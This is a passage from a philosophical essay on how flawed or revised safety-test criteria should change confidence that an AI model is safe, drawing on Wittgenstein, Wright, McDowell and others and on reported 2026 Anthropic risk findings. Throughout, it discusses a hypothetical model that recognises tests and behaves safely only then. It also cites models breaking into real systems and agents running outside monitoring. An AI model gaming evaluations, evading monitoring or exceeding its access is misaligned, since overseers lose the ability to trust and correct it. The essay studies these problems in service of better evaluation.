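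P(safe | pass) = *v*·*a* + (1 − *v*)·*b*

Here *v* is the probability, given the pass, that the criteria are valid. The probability that *m* is safe is *a* if *m* passed valid criteria and *b* if it passed invalid ones. Take *a* = 0.98 and *b* = 0.70. (The numbers are invented, and real evaluators seldom know them.) Someone who is fairly confident in the test, with *v* = 0.8, should then believe that *m* is safe with probability

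0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.924.

Then the news about the Hindi replies arrives and *v* drops to 0.3. The probability becomes

0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.784.

*m* is still much more likely to be safe than not, but the probability that it is unsafe has almost tripled, from 7.6% to 21.6%. Whether that is a large change depends on what the reader cares about. A school might accept the first figure but not the second, even though nobody has found a harmful reply.

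The probability cannot fall below 0.70 while *b* keeps that value, however badly the test turns out to be broken. In Pollock's terms, an undercutting defeater lowers *v* and so moves the probability towards *b*, whereas a rebutting defeater, such as the six sets of instructions, lowers both *a* and *b*.

Much therefore depends on *b*. If invalid criteria pass safe and unsafe systems equally often, and the flaws in the criteria are unrelated to how safe *m* is, the pass carries no information and *b* is the probability that *m* is safe given everything else the evaluators know. That other evidence, Peirce's other fibres, might include how the developer trained *m* and how similar models have behaved in use. But some defects favour unsafe systems. If a test is easy to recognise as a test, a model that behaves safely only when it detects a test will pass easily. A pass on such a test could leave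 *b* lower than it was before the test. With *b* = 0.40 and *v* = 0.3, the probability that *m* is safe is only 0.574.

It also matters that *v* is the probability of validity given the pass, because the pass is itself some evidence about the test. Suppose the evaluators start out 85% sure that their criteria are valid. Valid criteria would pass a model like *m* 60% of the time, and invalid ones, being lax, 90% of the time. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

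*v* = (0.85 × 0.6) / (0.85 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.9) ≈ 0.79.

A lax test would tend to produce a pass, so a pass here should make the evaluators slightly more suspicious that the test is lax. The effect would be larger for a test that nearly everything passes.

### Anthropic's corrected February rating

In August 2026 Anthropic changed its published verdict on the risk that individuals or small groups use its models to make known ("non-novel") chemical or biological weapons. In February, it had rated its models' contribution to that risk as "very low but not negligible". It had also concluded that it met the standard it recommends for the industry, which calls for a strong argument that a company's products would not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

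The February argument relied on Anthropic's safeguards, not on the models being unable to help an attacker. Anthropic was unsure how much the stronger models could help. The main safeguards were classifiers, which are programs that check requests and replies in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic argued that an amateur would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and that reliable ways around the classifiers were rare. Some customers had exemptions. One life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, government users with security clearances had their own product, and a few hundred other people had exemptions too. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it expected the classifiers to be down only rarely. It also regularly sent identical prompts to three of its platforms to check that all three blocked the same content.

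None of those checks covered the platforms on which contractors talk to the models and rate their replies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run on any of that traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so reviewers could not be alerted. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers.

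Anthropic then used one of its models to review the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately try to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. But it now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low" instead of the "very low" it had published, because the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

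This verdict changed because of new facts, not new criteria. The classifiers were already off in February, but nobody writing the report at the time knew it. The question in August was the same as in February and concerned the same date. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists reworded thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, but none for known weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document by the security blog ai.rud.is, likewise links the retroactive change to the non-novel weapons category and the gap in the classifiers.

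The ratings are loosely defined, though. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) writes that he knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and he suspects that such conclusions are partly a matter of feel. An outsider therefore can't calculate whether 50,000 unfiltered users were enough to move the rating by one step. But the direction of the change is hard to dispute, wherever the boundary lies.

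The record view can describe all this. It will always be true that Anthropic published "very low" in February, on the information it then had. But Anthropic later corrected its statement of how risky its models had been, as Peirce's colleagues had to correct their figures for gravity.

In Pollock's terms, the discovery undercut the February rating by removing one of its premises, that the classifiers covered nearly all the traffic that mattered. It was also direct evidence against the rating, since giving thousands of poorly vetted people unfiltered access is a risk. The transcript review eased some of the worry about what those people had done, but it could not restore the original rating, which was about how likely a catastrophe was. Eleven months of unfiltered access was a risk even if nobody misused it.

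In August, Anthropic also raised a different rating from "very low" to "low", and the two are easy to confuse. This one covers the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with it. It was a new rating for a later period, not a correction of the February one. Anthropic raised it because its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The Next Web reports that the company thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. In the formula, *v* falls and *a* stays the same, because the arguments would be as reassuring as before if they were sound, but Anthropic had become less sure that they were.

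### The pessimistic induction

If earlier criteria keep turning out to be faulty, the current ones may be faulty too. Philosophers of science call this argument the pessimistic induction, and Larry Laudan gave its best-known version in 1981. Theories of a heat fluid and of a light-carrying ether explained a good deal and made successful predictions, but scientists later rejected them. Today's theories are also successful, so scientists will probably reject many of them too. Applied to safety tests, the argument is that past criteria looked sound to their users but proved faulty, and evaluators have no special reason to think the current criteria are different. The current criteria are therefore probably faulty as well, and *v* should be low for every pass.

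Anthropic's August report gives some support to this. The company tries to keep its models' written reasoning from affecting their training rewards, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reassuring reasoning, which would make monitoring it for signs of bad intent less informative. In passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic estimates that the reasoning had leaked into the rewards in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. It admits that it had previously believed nearly all such leaks were fixed, "only to discover additional sources". It had also repeatedly trained models on transcripts it meant to exclude, partly because a misconfigured filter had gone unnoticed for several generations of models. These faults are in training rather than in a test's criteria, but they undermine safety verdicts in the same way. The Next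 Web reports that after the classifier gap, Anthropic itself drew the pessimist's conclusion that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

One reply is that a faulty test can still give the right verdict. For example, Anthropic's update to its virology test changed two models' scores but neither verdict. The history of revisions makes it very likely that current criteria contain some error, but *v* concerns the separate question of whether they contain one big enough to flip a verdict.

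Another reply is that finding and removing a fault can leave a test better than anyone had reason to think it was before. Suppose the evaluators repair the Hindi grader, search for similar problems in other languages, and find that *m* still passes. They might reasonably raise *v* to 0.9, which gives

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.952.

That is more than the 0.924 they started with. The pessimist will answer that a team which missed one fault for months has probably missed others.

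Both sides have a point, and a small model shows when each is right. Suppose tests of this kind contain two serious faults on average, though some contain many more. A search catches each fault with probability *d*, and it finds *k* faults, which the evaluators repair. On one standard way of modelling the variation (a Poisson number of faults whose rate has a gamma distribution with shape 2 and mean 2), the expected number of faults still in the test is

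(1 − *d*)(2 + *k*) / (1 + *d*).

The pessimist is right that *k* counts against the test, since each fault found suggests that the test started out worse than average. But *d* matters more. If a thorough search with *d* = 0.9 finds three faults, the evaluators should expect about 0.3 to remain, far fewer than the two they expected before the search. If a cursory search with *d* = 0.3 finds three, they should expect about 2.7 to remain, which is more than they expected before removing any.

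So a reader who hears that evaluators have repaired a test should ask how they found the fault. If they found it by accident or through a tip, that suggests *d* is low. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which AI agents were running at Anthropic outside its monitoring, and staff noticed only because one of them had deleted a large number of computing jobs. Finding a fault that way gives little evidence about how many others there are.

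Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more reassuring search. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. That scan had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case turned up in August, when staff were gathering material to share with METR. At that point the pessimist had good reason to expect a fifth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first stage had flagged. This search found all four known cases again and no others as severe. The lack of new cases is informative because a search that caught only half of such incidents would have had about a 6% chance of finding all four. That figure slightly overstates the evidence that the search is reliable, because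 its designers knew what the four cases looked like, and an incident of an unfamiliar kind might be harder to catch.

The pessimistic induction therefore doesn't justify the same low value of *v* for every pass, but it puts the burden on evaluators to show that they looked for faults in a way that would have found them.

### Whether there is a fact to find

This view assumes that "safe" has a settled meaning and evaluators only have to find out whether it applies to *m*. That seems right for the Hindi replies, since full instructions for causing serious harm were unsafe under both versions. In the partial-help case, however, the meaning may have shifted. The definition of θ counts replies that would "really help" someone cause "serious harm", and the evaluators who wrote version 2 may have changed their minds about what counts as help. If they did, there are two percentages, one that includes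 partial help and one that does not. *m* could be below 1% on one and above 1% on the other, and perfect evidence about both would not show which one "safe" refers to.

The formula has the same limitation, because the fall from 0.924 to 0.784 measures a loss of confidence only if "safe" means the same thing in both lines. If version 2 is a redefinition, the two numbers are probabilities of different claims, and their difference does not measure how far the spring evaluators were misled.

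A fallibilist can answer by defining the aim in terms of actual deaths and injuries. Version 2 is then better if partial help gets people hurt, which is a factual question evaluators could investigate. This works well for catastrophes, because hardly anyone disputes that a man-made pandemic would be one. It is harder to apply to some other things evaluators test for. In the August report, as thezvi quotes it, Anthropic defines a misaligned computation partly as one that a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Two evaluators could know everything about what a model computed and still disagree about whether a reasonable person would object to it, and they could not settle the disagreement by testing the model further.

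## The view that criteria partly fix what "safe" means

On this view, the criteria people use to decide whether a model is "safe" supply part of the word's meaning. Two evaluators who agree about everything a model computed but disagree about whether it is "safe" may therefore mean different things by the word. There are still facts about how the model behaves, but the criteria help determine which of those facts would make "the model is safe" true.

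### Criterion and symptom

The idea comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used "criterion" more narrowly than evaluators do. The *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students at Cambridge in 1933–34, explains the term with a medical example. Suppose doctors define angina (here a throat infection, not the heart condition) as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. If asked why they say a patient has angina, they might answer that they found the bacillus in the patient's blood, which is the defining criterion. They might instead answer that the patient's throat is inflamed, which is only a symptom, because doctors had to learn from experience that inflamed throats and the bacillus go together. So "anyone with this bacillus has angina" more or less restates the definition, while "anyone with an inflamed throat has angina" is a hypothesis that one patient with an inflamed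 throat and no bacillus would refute.

Whether a refusal is a criterion of safety or a symptom of it depends on how much "safe" covers. If a user asks *m* for a nerve agent recipe and *m* withholds it, *m* has behaved safely on that occasion, at least in the respect the test is about. Withholding the recipe is a criterion of safe conduct here because it is part of what safe conduct means in this case. The words of a refusal are a symptom, since a model can write "I can't help with that" and then help. But "*m* is safe" also covers requests that nobody has sent yet. For that larger claim, *m*'s record of withholding recipes looks more like a symptom, as the inflamed throat is. The record is good evidence if models that behave well in tests also behave well elsewhere, and whether they do is an empirical question.

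A developer could make the record a criterion of safety by defining "safe" as meeting version 1's limit, but then "safe" would mean only "conformed".

Most people who use the word "safe" have never chosen between these options. Wittgenstein thought this was normal and did not have to be "a deplorable lack of clarity". When people are asked which phenomenon is the criterion and which is the symptom, they can usually answer only by making an arbitrary decision on the spot. Doctors use the names of diseases without ever deciding this, and they may later define a disease by what used to be a symptom.

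### What someone who asserts "safe" expects

Some of Wittgenstein's readers hoped that criteria could do more than explain words, and could answer sceptics who doubt whether anyone knows, say, that another person is in pain. Wright (1984), in *Second Thoughts about Criteria*, lists five features that these readers usually gave to the criteria for a claim P:

1. Someone who recognises that the criteria hold can thereby know P, and a sceptic cannot undermine this knowledge.
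2. The criteria are necessarily good evidence for P, and so help to fix what P means.
3. P typically has several criteria.
4. The criteria are public, as behaviour is and private feelings are not.
5. The support that the criteria give is always defeasible.

The bacillus in the angina example lacks the fifth feature, because finding it settles whether someone has angina. Wright notes that without this feature, criteria would hardly differ from the conditions under which P is true. But he doubts that the fifth feature is compatible with the first or the second.

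The main reason is that an assertion includes an expectation about the future. A chess player can advance a bishop while fully expecting to have to move it back, but nobody can responsibly assert something while fully expecting to have to retract it. People who assert P, and think themselves justified, expect that later information will not overturn P, and they are entitled to be surprised if it does. Having no view about whether it will is not enough, because assertions give other people information to act on. A school could hardly act on "*m* is safe" if the evaluators added that they had no idea whether next week's findings would make them retract it. So even where everyone agrees that the criteria for P hold, asserting P means more than asserting that they hold.

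A sceptic can therefore always ask what makes that expectation reasonable. One possible reply is that the word "safe" simply works this way, so grounds for calling a model safe are also grounds for expecting the claim to last. Wright thinks this reply only changes the sceptic's question to why anyone should accept these grounds for applying a word that implies so much.

For evaluators, this marks a difference between two things they might announce. "*m* passed version 1" involves no expectation about later discoveries, beyond the expectation that the record is accurate. "*m* is safe" involves the expectation that, for example, nobody will find full weapons instructions among the Hindi replies. Evaluators whose tests have needed a serious repair every few months may be entitled to announce the pass and not to call *m* safe. They don't have to foresee every revision, though, because what Wright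 describes is an expectation about new information, not about new vocabulary. If version 2 flags partial help that version 1 allowed, the spring evaluators were not wrong merely because they failed to predict a new rule. (Wright later built a notion of truth, superassertibility, on the idea of surviving further information.)

The conflict with the second feature is easiest to see in Wright's example of Jones, who sits miserably in a dentist's waiting room and behaves exactly as people with toothache do. An observer who has no reason to doubt that Jones has toothache, and no better explanation of his behaviour, can reasonably believe that he has it. But suppose many people had been faking toothache to get out of compulsory games. There might not be enough faking to suggest that Jones in particular was faking, but still enough to stop observers from drawing firm conclusions from such behaviour.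 A ground that can fail once can fail often, and whether it does depends on how the world turns out. It is therefore hard to see how a defeasible ground could be *necessarily* good evidence, though it may in fact be good evidence.

The same could happen to refusals. Suppose 200 models have met version 1's limit and evaluators have since had to stop calling 4 of them "safe". People would keep relying on the test. If evaluators had had to stop calling 90 of them safe, mostly because the models turned out to recognise the test, people would stop relying on it, even if nobody had shown that any of the 90 was dangerous.

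A defender of criteria might say that refusals make it reasonable to believe that *m* is safe, provided that the evaluator has no reason to expect information that would force a withdrawal, or even to keep an open mind about it. Wright objects that the refusals then contribute nothing. An evaluator who meets this condition must have reason to think that no such information will come. But a reason to think that all future evidence will support "*m* is safe" is already a reason to believe that *m* is safe. Replacing the refusals with "*m*'s name begins with a consonant" would give an equally true statement, so by this test the consonant would be a criterion of safety too. Wright leaves open whether a better wording could avoid the problem.

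Criteria may still contribute to meaning. Wright also argues that some grounds must hold by convention, at least for philosophers who explain the meaning of a claim by the conditions under which people may assert it. Suppose that every ground for calling a model safe needed empirical support. To show that refusals go with safety, evaluators would have to compare them with something they already accepted as showing safety, such as specialists' opinions of the replies. Those opinions would need support in turn, so the evaluators could never start. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about toothache. Someone who infers toothache from a red patch on the cheek can explain that the patch has always appeared when people held their cheeks in the usual way. Asked why holding the cheek shows toothache, they soon run out of answers and "have come down to conventions".

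So Wright suggests a weaker notion of a criterion, on which criteria still fix a word's content but are not necessarily good evidence that it applies. People can start applying a word on certain grounds without doing research first, but experience can later discredit the practice. This fits refusals rather well. The first people to call a chatbot safe because it refused to give a bomb recipe did not misuse the word, and they did not need a trial to justify using it. They could still learn later that such refusals are a poor guide to what a chatbot does when someone words the request differently.

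### Two models with the same record

The first feature, knowledge, faces an objection that Wright credits to the philosopher John McDowell. Knowing P requires a conclusive basis for believing it. A conclusive basis remains conclusive when more information is added, but defeasible support can be lost. So recognising that defeasible criteria hold is not enough to know P.

McDowell developed the point in the lecture *Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge* (1982) by comparing two cases in which the same criteria are met but the claim they support is true in only one. For example, suppose *m* and another model, *n*, each give 8 unsafe replies out of 1,000. *m* behaves the same way in ordinary use, whereas *n* detects tests and behaves well only during them, which nobody has discovered. If the evaluators' evidence consists of the met criteria, it is the same for both models. It is then hard to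 see how they could know that *m* is safe, because they have observed nothing that distinguishes it from *n*.

Agreeing to use a criterion does not make it reliable. Wright imagines people who have agreed to forecast a dry March whenever snowdrops are out before February. Their agreement would be a superstition unless early snowdrops were in fact followed by dry Marches, which would take evidence to establish. An industry could likewise agree that a certain refusal rate entitles a developer to say "we know that our model is safe", but the agreement would not make the statement any more reliable.

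Another response is to weaken what a claim to know means. "The evaluators know that *m* is safe" could mean only that, on their present information, the criteria are met and nothing defeats them. Then the autumn discovery would not contradict the spring claim, just as "it is not raining" said today does not contradict "it is raining" said yesterday. This resembles the record view. Wright points out the odd result that the evaluators could truly say they knew in spring that *m* was safe but no longer know it, although they have forgotten nothing and *m* has not changed, whereas on the ordinary understanding they never knew it.

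McDowell's own solution is to deny that the criteria hold in both cases. On this reading of Wittgenstein, the circumstances decide whether a piece of behaviour is a criterion. When someone fakes pain, the groans only look like a criterion of pain. When the pain is real, it shows in the groans, and an observer who hears them can know that the person is in pain. A criterion that really holds then guarantees the claim, though people can still be wrong about whether it holds. On this view, *n*'s refusals were never a criterion of safety, because *n* gave them in a test it recognised as a test, but *m*'s refusals may have been one.

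Dennis (2014), in *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge*, argues that this creates a problem for McDowell's treatment of perception. McDowell starts from the sceptic's premise that genuine and illusory experiences are indistinguishable, and concludes that perception can give support that nothing could defeat. Dennis thinks McDowell has to give up either the premise or the conclusion. The evaluators are in a similar position. If nothing available to them distinguishes *m* from *n*, it doesn't help them much to be told that they have conclusive support in one of the two cases. But McDowell's reading does affect what they should investigate. They would learn little from another thousand refusals under the same conditions, and more from finding out whether the models could detect that they were being tested.

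### Criteria and standards

In *The Claim of Reason* (1979), the American philosopher Stanley Cavell started from the ordinary criteria that officials and judges use and distinguished them from standards. Criteria determine what kind of thing is being judged and which of its features count, while standards determine how well it has to do on those features. In diving, a clean entry into the water is a criterion, and how much splash loses a diver a point is a matter of standards. Two judges who share all their criteria can still give the same dive different marks because their standards differ.

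The "criteria" of a safety evaluation include both criteria in Cavell's sense and standards. The rubric, which determines what makes a reply unsafe, contains the criteria, and the limit is a standard. If the evaluators lowered the limit from 10 to 5, *m* would fail with its 8 unsafe replies, but everybody would still mean the same thing by "unsafe reply". If they instead changed the rubric so that partial help counted as unsafe, *m* could fail with the limit still at 10, because more of its replies would count as unsafe. Changing the limit therefore threatens the meaning of a verdict less than redefining "unsafe reply" does, even when it causes more models to fail.

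Cavell thought that Wittgenstein's criteria work without this second step. Once people see that something is a chair, they do not go on to consider how well it meets the criteria for being one. "Safe" seems closer to diving, since people grade safety and argue about how much is enough. Someone can understand what an unsafe reply is without knowing whether 10 in 1,000 is too many.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cavell, Stanley* (1998), Cavell stayed close to the usual interpretation in holding that criteria fix how a word works by linking it to other words. But he denied that criteria could prove a sceptic wrong, because we use them to identify what a thing is, not to establish whether it is really there. People who fake pain satisfy the criteria of pain, which is why they are faking pain and not tiredness. By the same reasoning, *n* satisfies the criteria of safety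 in the test because it does what a safe model does, and this makes its conduct an imitation of safety. McDowell would say that *n* only seemed to meet the criteria. For both philosophers, *n*'s refusals do not establish what it does outside the test.

### Whether new criteria make a new concept

If criteria help to fix meaning, new criteria might create a new concept. The philosopher Norman Malcolm, who had studied with Wittgenstein, argued this about dreams in *Dreaming* (1959). He held that the criterion of someone's having had a dream is "that upon awaking he tells a dream". By then sleep researchers had begun to study dreams through rapid eye movements. Dearden (1971) recounts in *Dreaming* that they woke some sleepers while their eyes were moving and others while their eyes were still. The first group often remembered a dream, while the second seldom did. At that stage the eye movements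 were a symptom of dreaming in Wittgenstein's sense. Psychologists later began counting them as evidence of a dream even when the sleeper woke with nothing to tell. Malcolm objected that this transforms the concept, so that "our subsequent discoveries do not pertain to dreaming".

A follower of Malcolm would say much the same about the six partial-help replies. On this view, the evaluators started to use "unsafe" for something else in autumn, rather than discovering that *m* had given 14 unsafe replies.

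Wittgenstein had warned about this kind of confusion in the *Blue Book*. Suppose scientists decide to call a decayed tooth that doesn't hurt "unconscious toothache". There is nothing wrong with this new convention, since anyone can translate it back into ordinary language, but it can mislead people into thinking that the scientists have made "a stupendous discovery", a kind of toothache that nobody feels. We can check a revised safety verdict by translating it back too. "*m* is less safe than we thought" sounds like a discovery about *m*. In the partial-help case it translates as "six of *m*'s replies gave partial help and then stopped", which the spring evaluators may have known and allowed. In the Hindi case it translates as "six of *m*'s replies gave full instructions", which is new information about *m* whatever we mean by "safe".

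The philosopher Hilary Putnam replied to Malcolm in *Dreaming and "Depth Grammar"* (1962). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming*, Putnam held that science updates concepts rather than replacing them. His example was multiple sclerosis, which is hard to diagnose because its symptoms resemble those of other diseases and few patients have all of them. If neurologists concluded that a certain virus causes it and began to diagnose it by the virus, then on Malcolm's account they would no longer be talking about multiple sclerosis. Putnam thought this plainly wrong, because the neurologists would have learned something about the disease their predecessors were already treating.

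Putnam is surely right about the Hindi replies. Treating the version 1 grader as the criterion of "unsafe", so that repairing it creates a new concept, would be scorer's discretion again. Malcolm's position also has an internal problem. He wanted to protect the ordinary concept of dreaming from the psychologists, but doubted whether sleepwalkers and people having nightmares are properly asleep. Dearden replies that excluding such cases distorts the ordinary concept more than adding new criteria does. Someone who insists that "safe" only ever meant "meets version 1" would likewise be changing the meaning they were trying to defend.

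Dearden proposes a middle position. The psychologists did alter the concept of dreaming, but as every science alters everyday concepts to make them precise enough to use, as chemists did with "water". "Developed" would be a fairer word than "altered", because the psychologists relied on a real correlation between eye movements and remembered dreams. Without that correlation, their new criterion would have had little to do with the old one.

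Putnam's example works because the old and new doctors are talking about the same disease, even if the old ones could not say what it was. When evaluators change a rubric, the comparable question is whether unsafe replies also share an underlying cause. If the same disposition leads a model to give full instructions in Hindi, partial help in English and working code for an attack, then a rubric that catches all three could be a better test of what version 1 was already meant to detect. If these replies have nothing in common except that people object to them, there is no hidden condition for version 2 to detect, and Malcolm's description is nearer the truth.

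### Cases that nobody foresaw

Both Malcolm and Putnam write as though the old concept had definite boundaries, which the new criteria either stay within or cross. Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who had worked closely with Wittgenstein, doubted that most concepts have such boundaries. In 1945 he introduced "open texture", which Hart later used for legal rules such as the ban on vehicles in the park. According to Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies.

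Waismann's first example is a cat in the next room. A speaker has seen it, stroked it and made it purr, but it later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and nothing in the way people have used the word "cat" settles which. The same is true of "gold", although chemists can identify gold with great precision, because a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and also give off a new kind of radiation.

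Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which a more exact rule can remedy. In an example from Shapiro and Roberts, people can make "tall" precise by agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. The limit in a safety test likewise replaces the vague "too many unsafe replies" with "more than 10 in 1,000". No rule can eliminate open texture, because nobody knows in advance what kind of doubtful case will arise.

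The doubt often arises when things that used to occur together begin to occur separately. Shapiro and Roberts take up an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, so the definition of "mother" didn't have to say which role counted. With egg donation, two different women could fill those roles. "Safe" has a similar history in AI. When a model could only write text, harm required a person to read the text and act on it, so a rubric could focus on the text's content. A model with access to tools can do damage by itself. It might refuse to explain how to delete a company's records and then delete them while cleaning up a disk. A rubric about replies doesn't cover that deletion, though the people who wrote it didn't decide to leave it out.

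Speakers can respond by extending the old word, letting it have several meanings, or coining new terms, as they did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Evaluators who report separately on harmful replies and harmful actions have coined new terms, which keeps the meaning of their old results clear. If they instead extend "safe" to cover both, readers may think an old pass covers actions that nobody tested.

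Ignorance can be mistaken for open texture. Ben-Yami (2025) objects that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. Not knowing whether the strange metal is gold is different from there being no answer, and a chemist might find out with one more measurement. Evaluators can confuse the two in either direction. They may call a hard case a matter of definition when they haven't checked whether the instructions work, or order more tests when they have already learned everything testing can show and still have to decide how to classify it.

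### What the world fixes and what people stipulate

Putnam later argued that a word such as "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the usual samples, whether or not anyone knows what that nature is. Scientists can therefore discover that everyone has been misclassifying some things. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view, but they point out that classification depends on what people want it for. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and botanists group them with oranges, and neither are mistaken.

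"Safe" has parts of both sorts. Whether a set of instructions produces a working nerve agent depends on chemistry. A reply that gives a working recipe is dangerous even if every specialist on the panel believes the recipe would fail. Evaluators can also be wrong about what a model can do when someone draws out its full ability, and about how many people are harmed through its use. For these parts, "safe" behaves much like "gold" or "multiple sclerosis".

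The limit is a stipulation. Evaluators can learn from experience what follows from allowing 10 unsafe replies in 1,000, and they may have excellent reasons for preferring 5, but there is no correct number for them to discover. The list of hazards is largely a stipulation too. MLCommons expanded its benchmark from seven kinds of hazard to 12 because it decided to include more, not because it had discovered that the others were harmful.

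Whether an answer "helps" an attacker is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of choice. Suppose a certain kind of partial answer raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 3%. Those figures are facts, and evaluators might badly misjudge them. But somebody still has to choose whether one extra percentage point counts as really helping, and further study of attackers wouldn't settle that. They can choose well or badly, given what they want the test to prevent. For example, if the attack would kill thousands of people, it would be strange to ignore a 50% increase in its chance of success.

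A single revision can involve both parts, and evaluators can sometimes separate them. Suppose version 1 allowed partial help as long as it was useless without the missing steps, and the version 2 grader flags six such replies. Specialists reread them and find that two contain everything a competent chemist would need, so those two broke version 1's rule and the old grader should have flagged them. The other four are incomplete and count as unsafe only because version 2 forbids partial help altogether. The correct count under version 1 was 8 + 2 = 10, exactly the limit. So *m* was safe in the sense the spring evaluators meant, but it fails in the sense the autumn evaluators adopted.

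Even this division depends on version 1 having been clear. Whether a reply is "useless without the missing steps" depends on whether the reader is a chemist or a schoolchild. If the rubric never specified the reader, the two replies are doubtful cases like Hart's toy car, and version 1 does not settle whether the count was 8, 9 or 10, although *m* passes on any of them.

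## The view that a pass is truth-like if it would survive revision

Because *m* passes whether its count is 8, 9 or 10, the evaluators can rely on the pass without deciding about the two doubtful replies. The fourth answer applies the same idea to future revisions of the criteria. On this answer, what matters about a pass is whether it would survive them. A pass that survived every revision would resemble a truth, because nobody who investigated further would have to take it back.

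### From the end of inquiry to superassertibility

Peirce explained truth in much this way. He thought that inquiry would lead people who began with opposite opinions to the same conclusion, and that "the truth" means the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed by all who investigate". Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, notes that Peirce seems to have expected this agreement to come about, whereas the view now named after him is only conditional. It holds that a statement is true if and only if anyone who investigated it under ideal conditions would believe it.

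Ideal conditions for judging a chatbot are hard to imagine, because the investigators would need to know, among other things, how *m* would answer requests that nobody has thought of yet. Putnam once proposed a more modest requirement, that conditions be good enough for the statement in question. To find out whether there is a chair in his study, he needs to be in the study, sober, with the lights on, and look. Nobody can yet say what conditions would be good enough for judging "*m* is safe".

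Wright's alternative, which he developed in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), does without ideal conditions. A statement is superassertible if and only if

- people have, or could get, a warrant for it, meaning good enough grounds to assert it; and
- some warrant for it would survive any scrutiny of where it came from, however close, and any addition to our information or other improvement of it, however extensive.

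People can start with an ordinary, careful investigation and ask whether its result would survive revision. They have to understand what makes one state of information better than another, but they don't need the idea of a state that nothing could improve.

A stable pass has the same form. *m*'s pass under version *k* is stable if and only if

- *u*ₖ(*m*) ≤ *L*ₖ; and
- *u*ⱼ(*m*) ≤ *L*ⱼ for every version *j* that admissible revisions could produce from version *k*.

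The main difference from Wright is that this definition varies the criteria instead of the information. New information bears on the question that the spring evaluators asked, but revising the criteria changes that question.

A pass is either stable or unstable, since a single admissible revision that turns it into a fail makes it unstable. But passes differ in the range of revisions they would survive. For example, a pass might survive any reasonable change of grader but become a fail if somebody lowered the limit by one.

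### Verdicts that settle without notice

In March 1965 the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published two papers on what it takes for a changing answer to settle. *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (Putnam, 1965) describes a machine that prints a series of answers to a yes-or-no question. It may switch between "yes" and "no" any finite number of times, and the last answer has to be correct, but there is no general way to tell which answer is the last. *Limiting recursion* (Gold, 1965) calls a problem "solved in the limit" if, after some finite point, all the guesses are correct and the same.

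A standard example is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. No algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. A trial-and-error procedure can, because it may revise its answer. It prints "no", runs the program, and prints "yes" if the program stops. If the program runs forever, the first answer was right, but no one could confirm this by watching the machine.

Now suppose that successive versions of a safety test give *m* these verdicts:

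pass, fail, pass, pass, pass, pass, …

Perhaps every later version will pass *m* too, in which case the verdict settled at version 3. Or perhaps version 20 will fail it. The first six verdicts are the same in both cases. Nor does settling on "pass" make the first pass stable, because version 2 overturned it. (How often real verdicts flip is something evaluators can measure.)

Putnam points out that people who always accept the latest answer will make only finitely many mistakes and will end up right, but the number of mistakes could still be very large. He therefore also considers procedures with a fixed cap on how many times the answer can change. A safety test would have such a cap if revised graders could flag new replies but never clear old ones. With the limit and the recorded replies held fixed, *m*'s count could only rise, so its verdict could change at most once, from pass to fail,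 and only a fail would be final. In practice, evaluators also clear replies, for example when they find that a grader has been flagging advice against drug use, and then there is no cap.

Both papers also require the final answer to be correct. Whether a program stops doesn't depend on what the machine prints. But a safety verdict might stop changing either because it is correct or because the evaluators have stopped investigating. Anyone who follows Peirce has to exclude the second case by asking whether the verdict would change if people kept investigating.

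Wright's argument implies that people can be justified in calling a pass stable even if nobody can tell that the verdict has settled. He argues that a justification isn't lost merely because time passes, and that people who are justified in believing something are also justified in expecting a sound investigation to confirm their belief. Good grounds for a claim are therefore also grounds for expecting it to last. Wright had earlier found this expectation in every responsible assertion. It is only as good as the grounds, and he notes that the evidence for a superassertible statement may stay weak forever.

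### Five graders

Evaluators can check a verdict under every version of the criteria they now think admissible, but not under versions nobody has written. Suppose they have five graders, each with reasonable defenders, and run all five on the recorded replies of *m* and another model, *w*. The limit is 10 unsafe replies.

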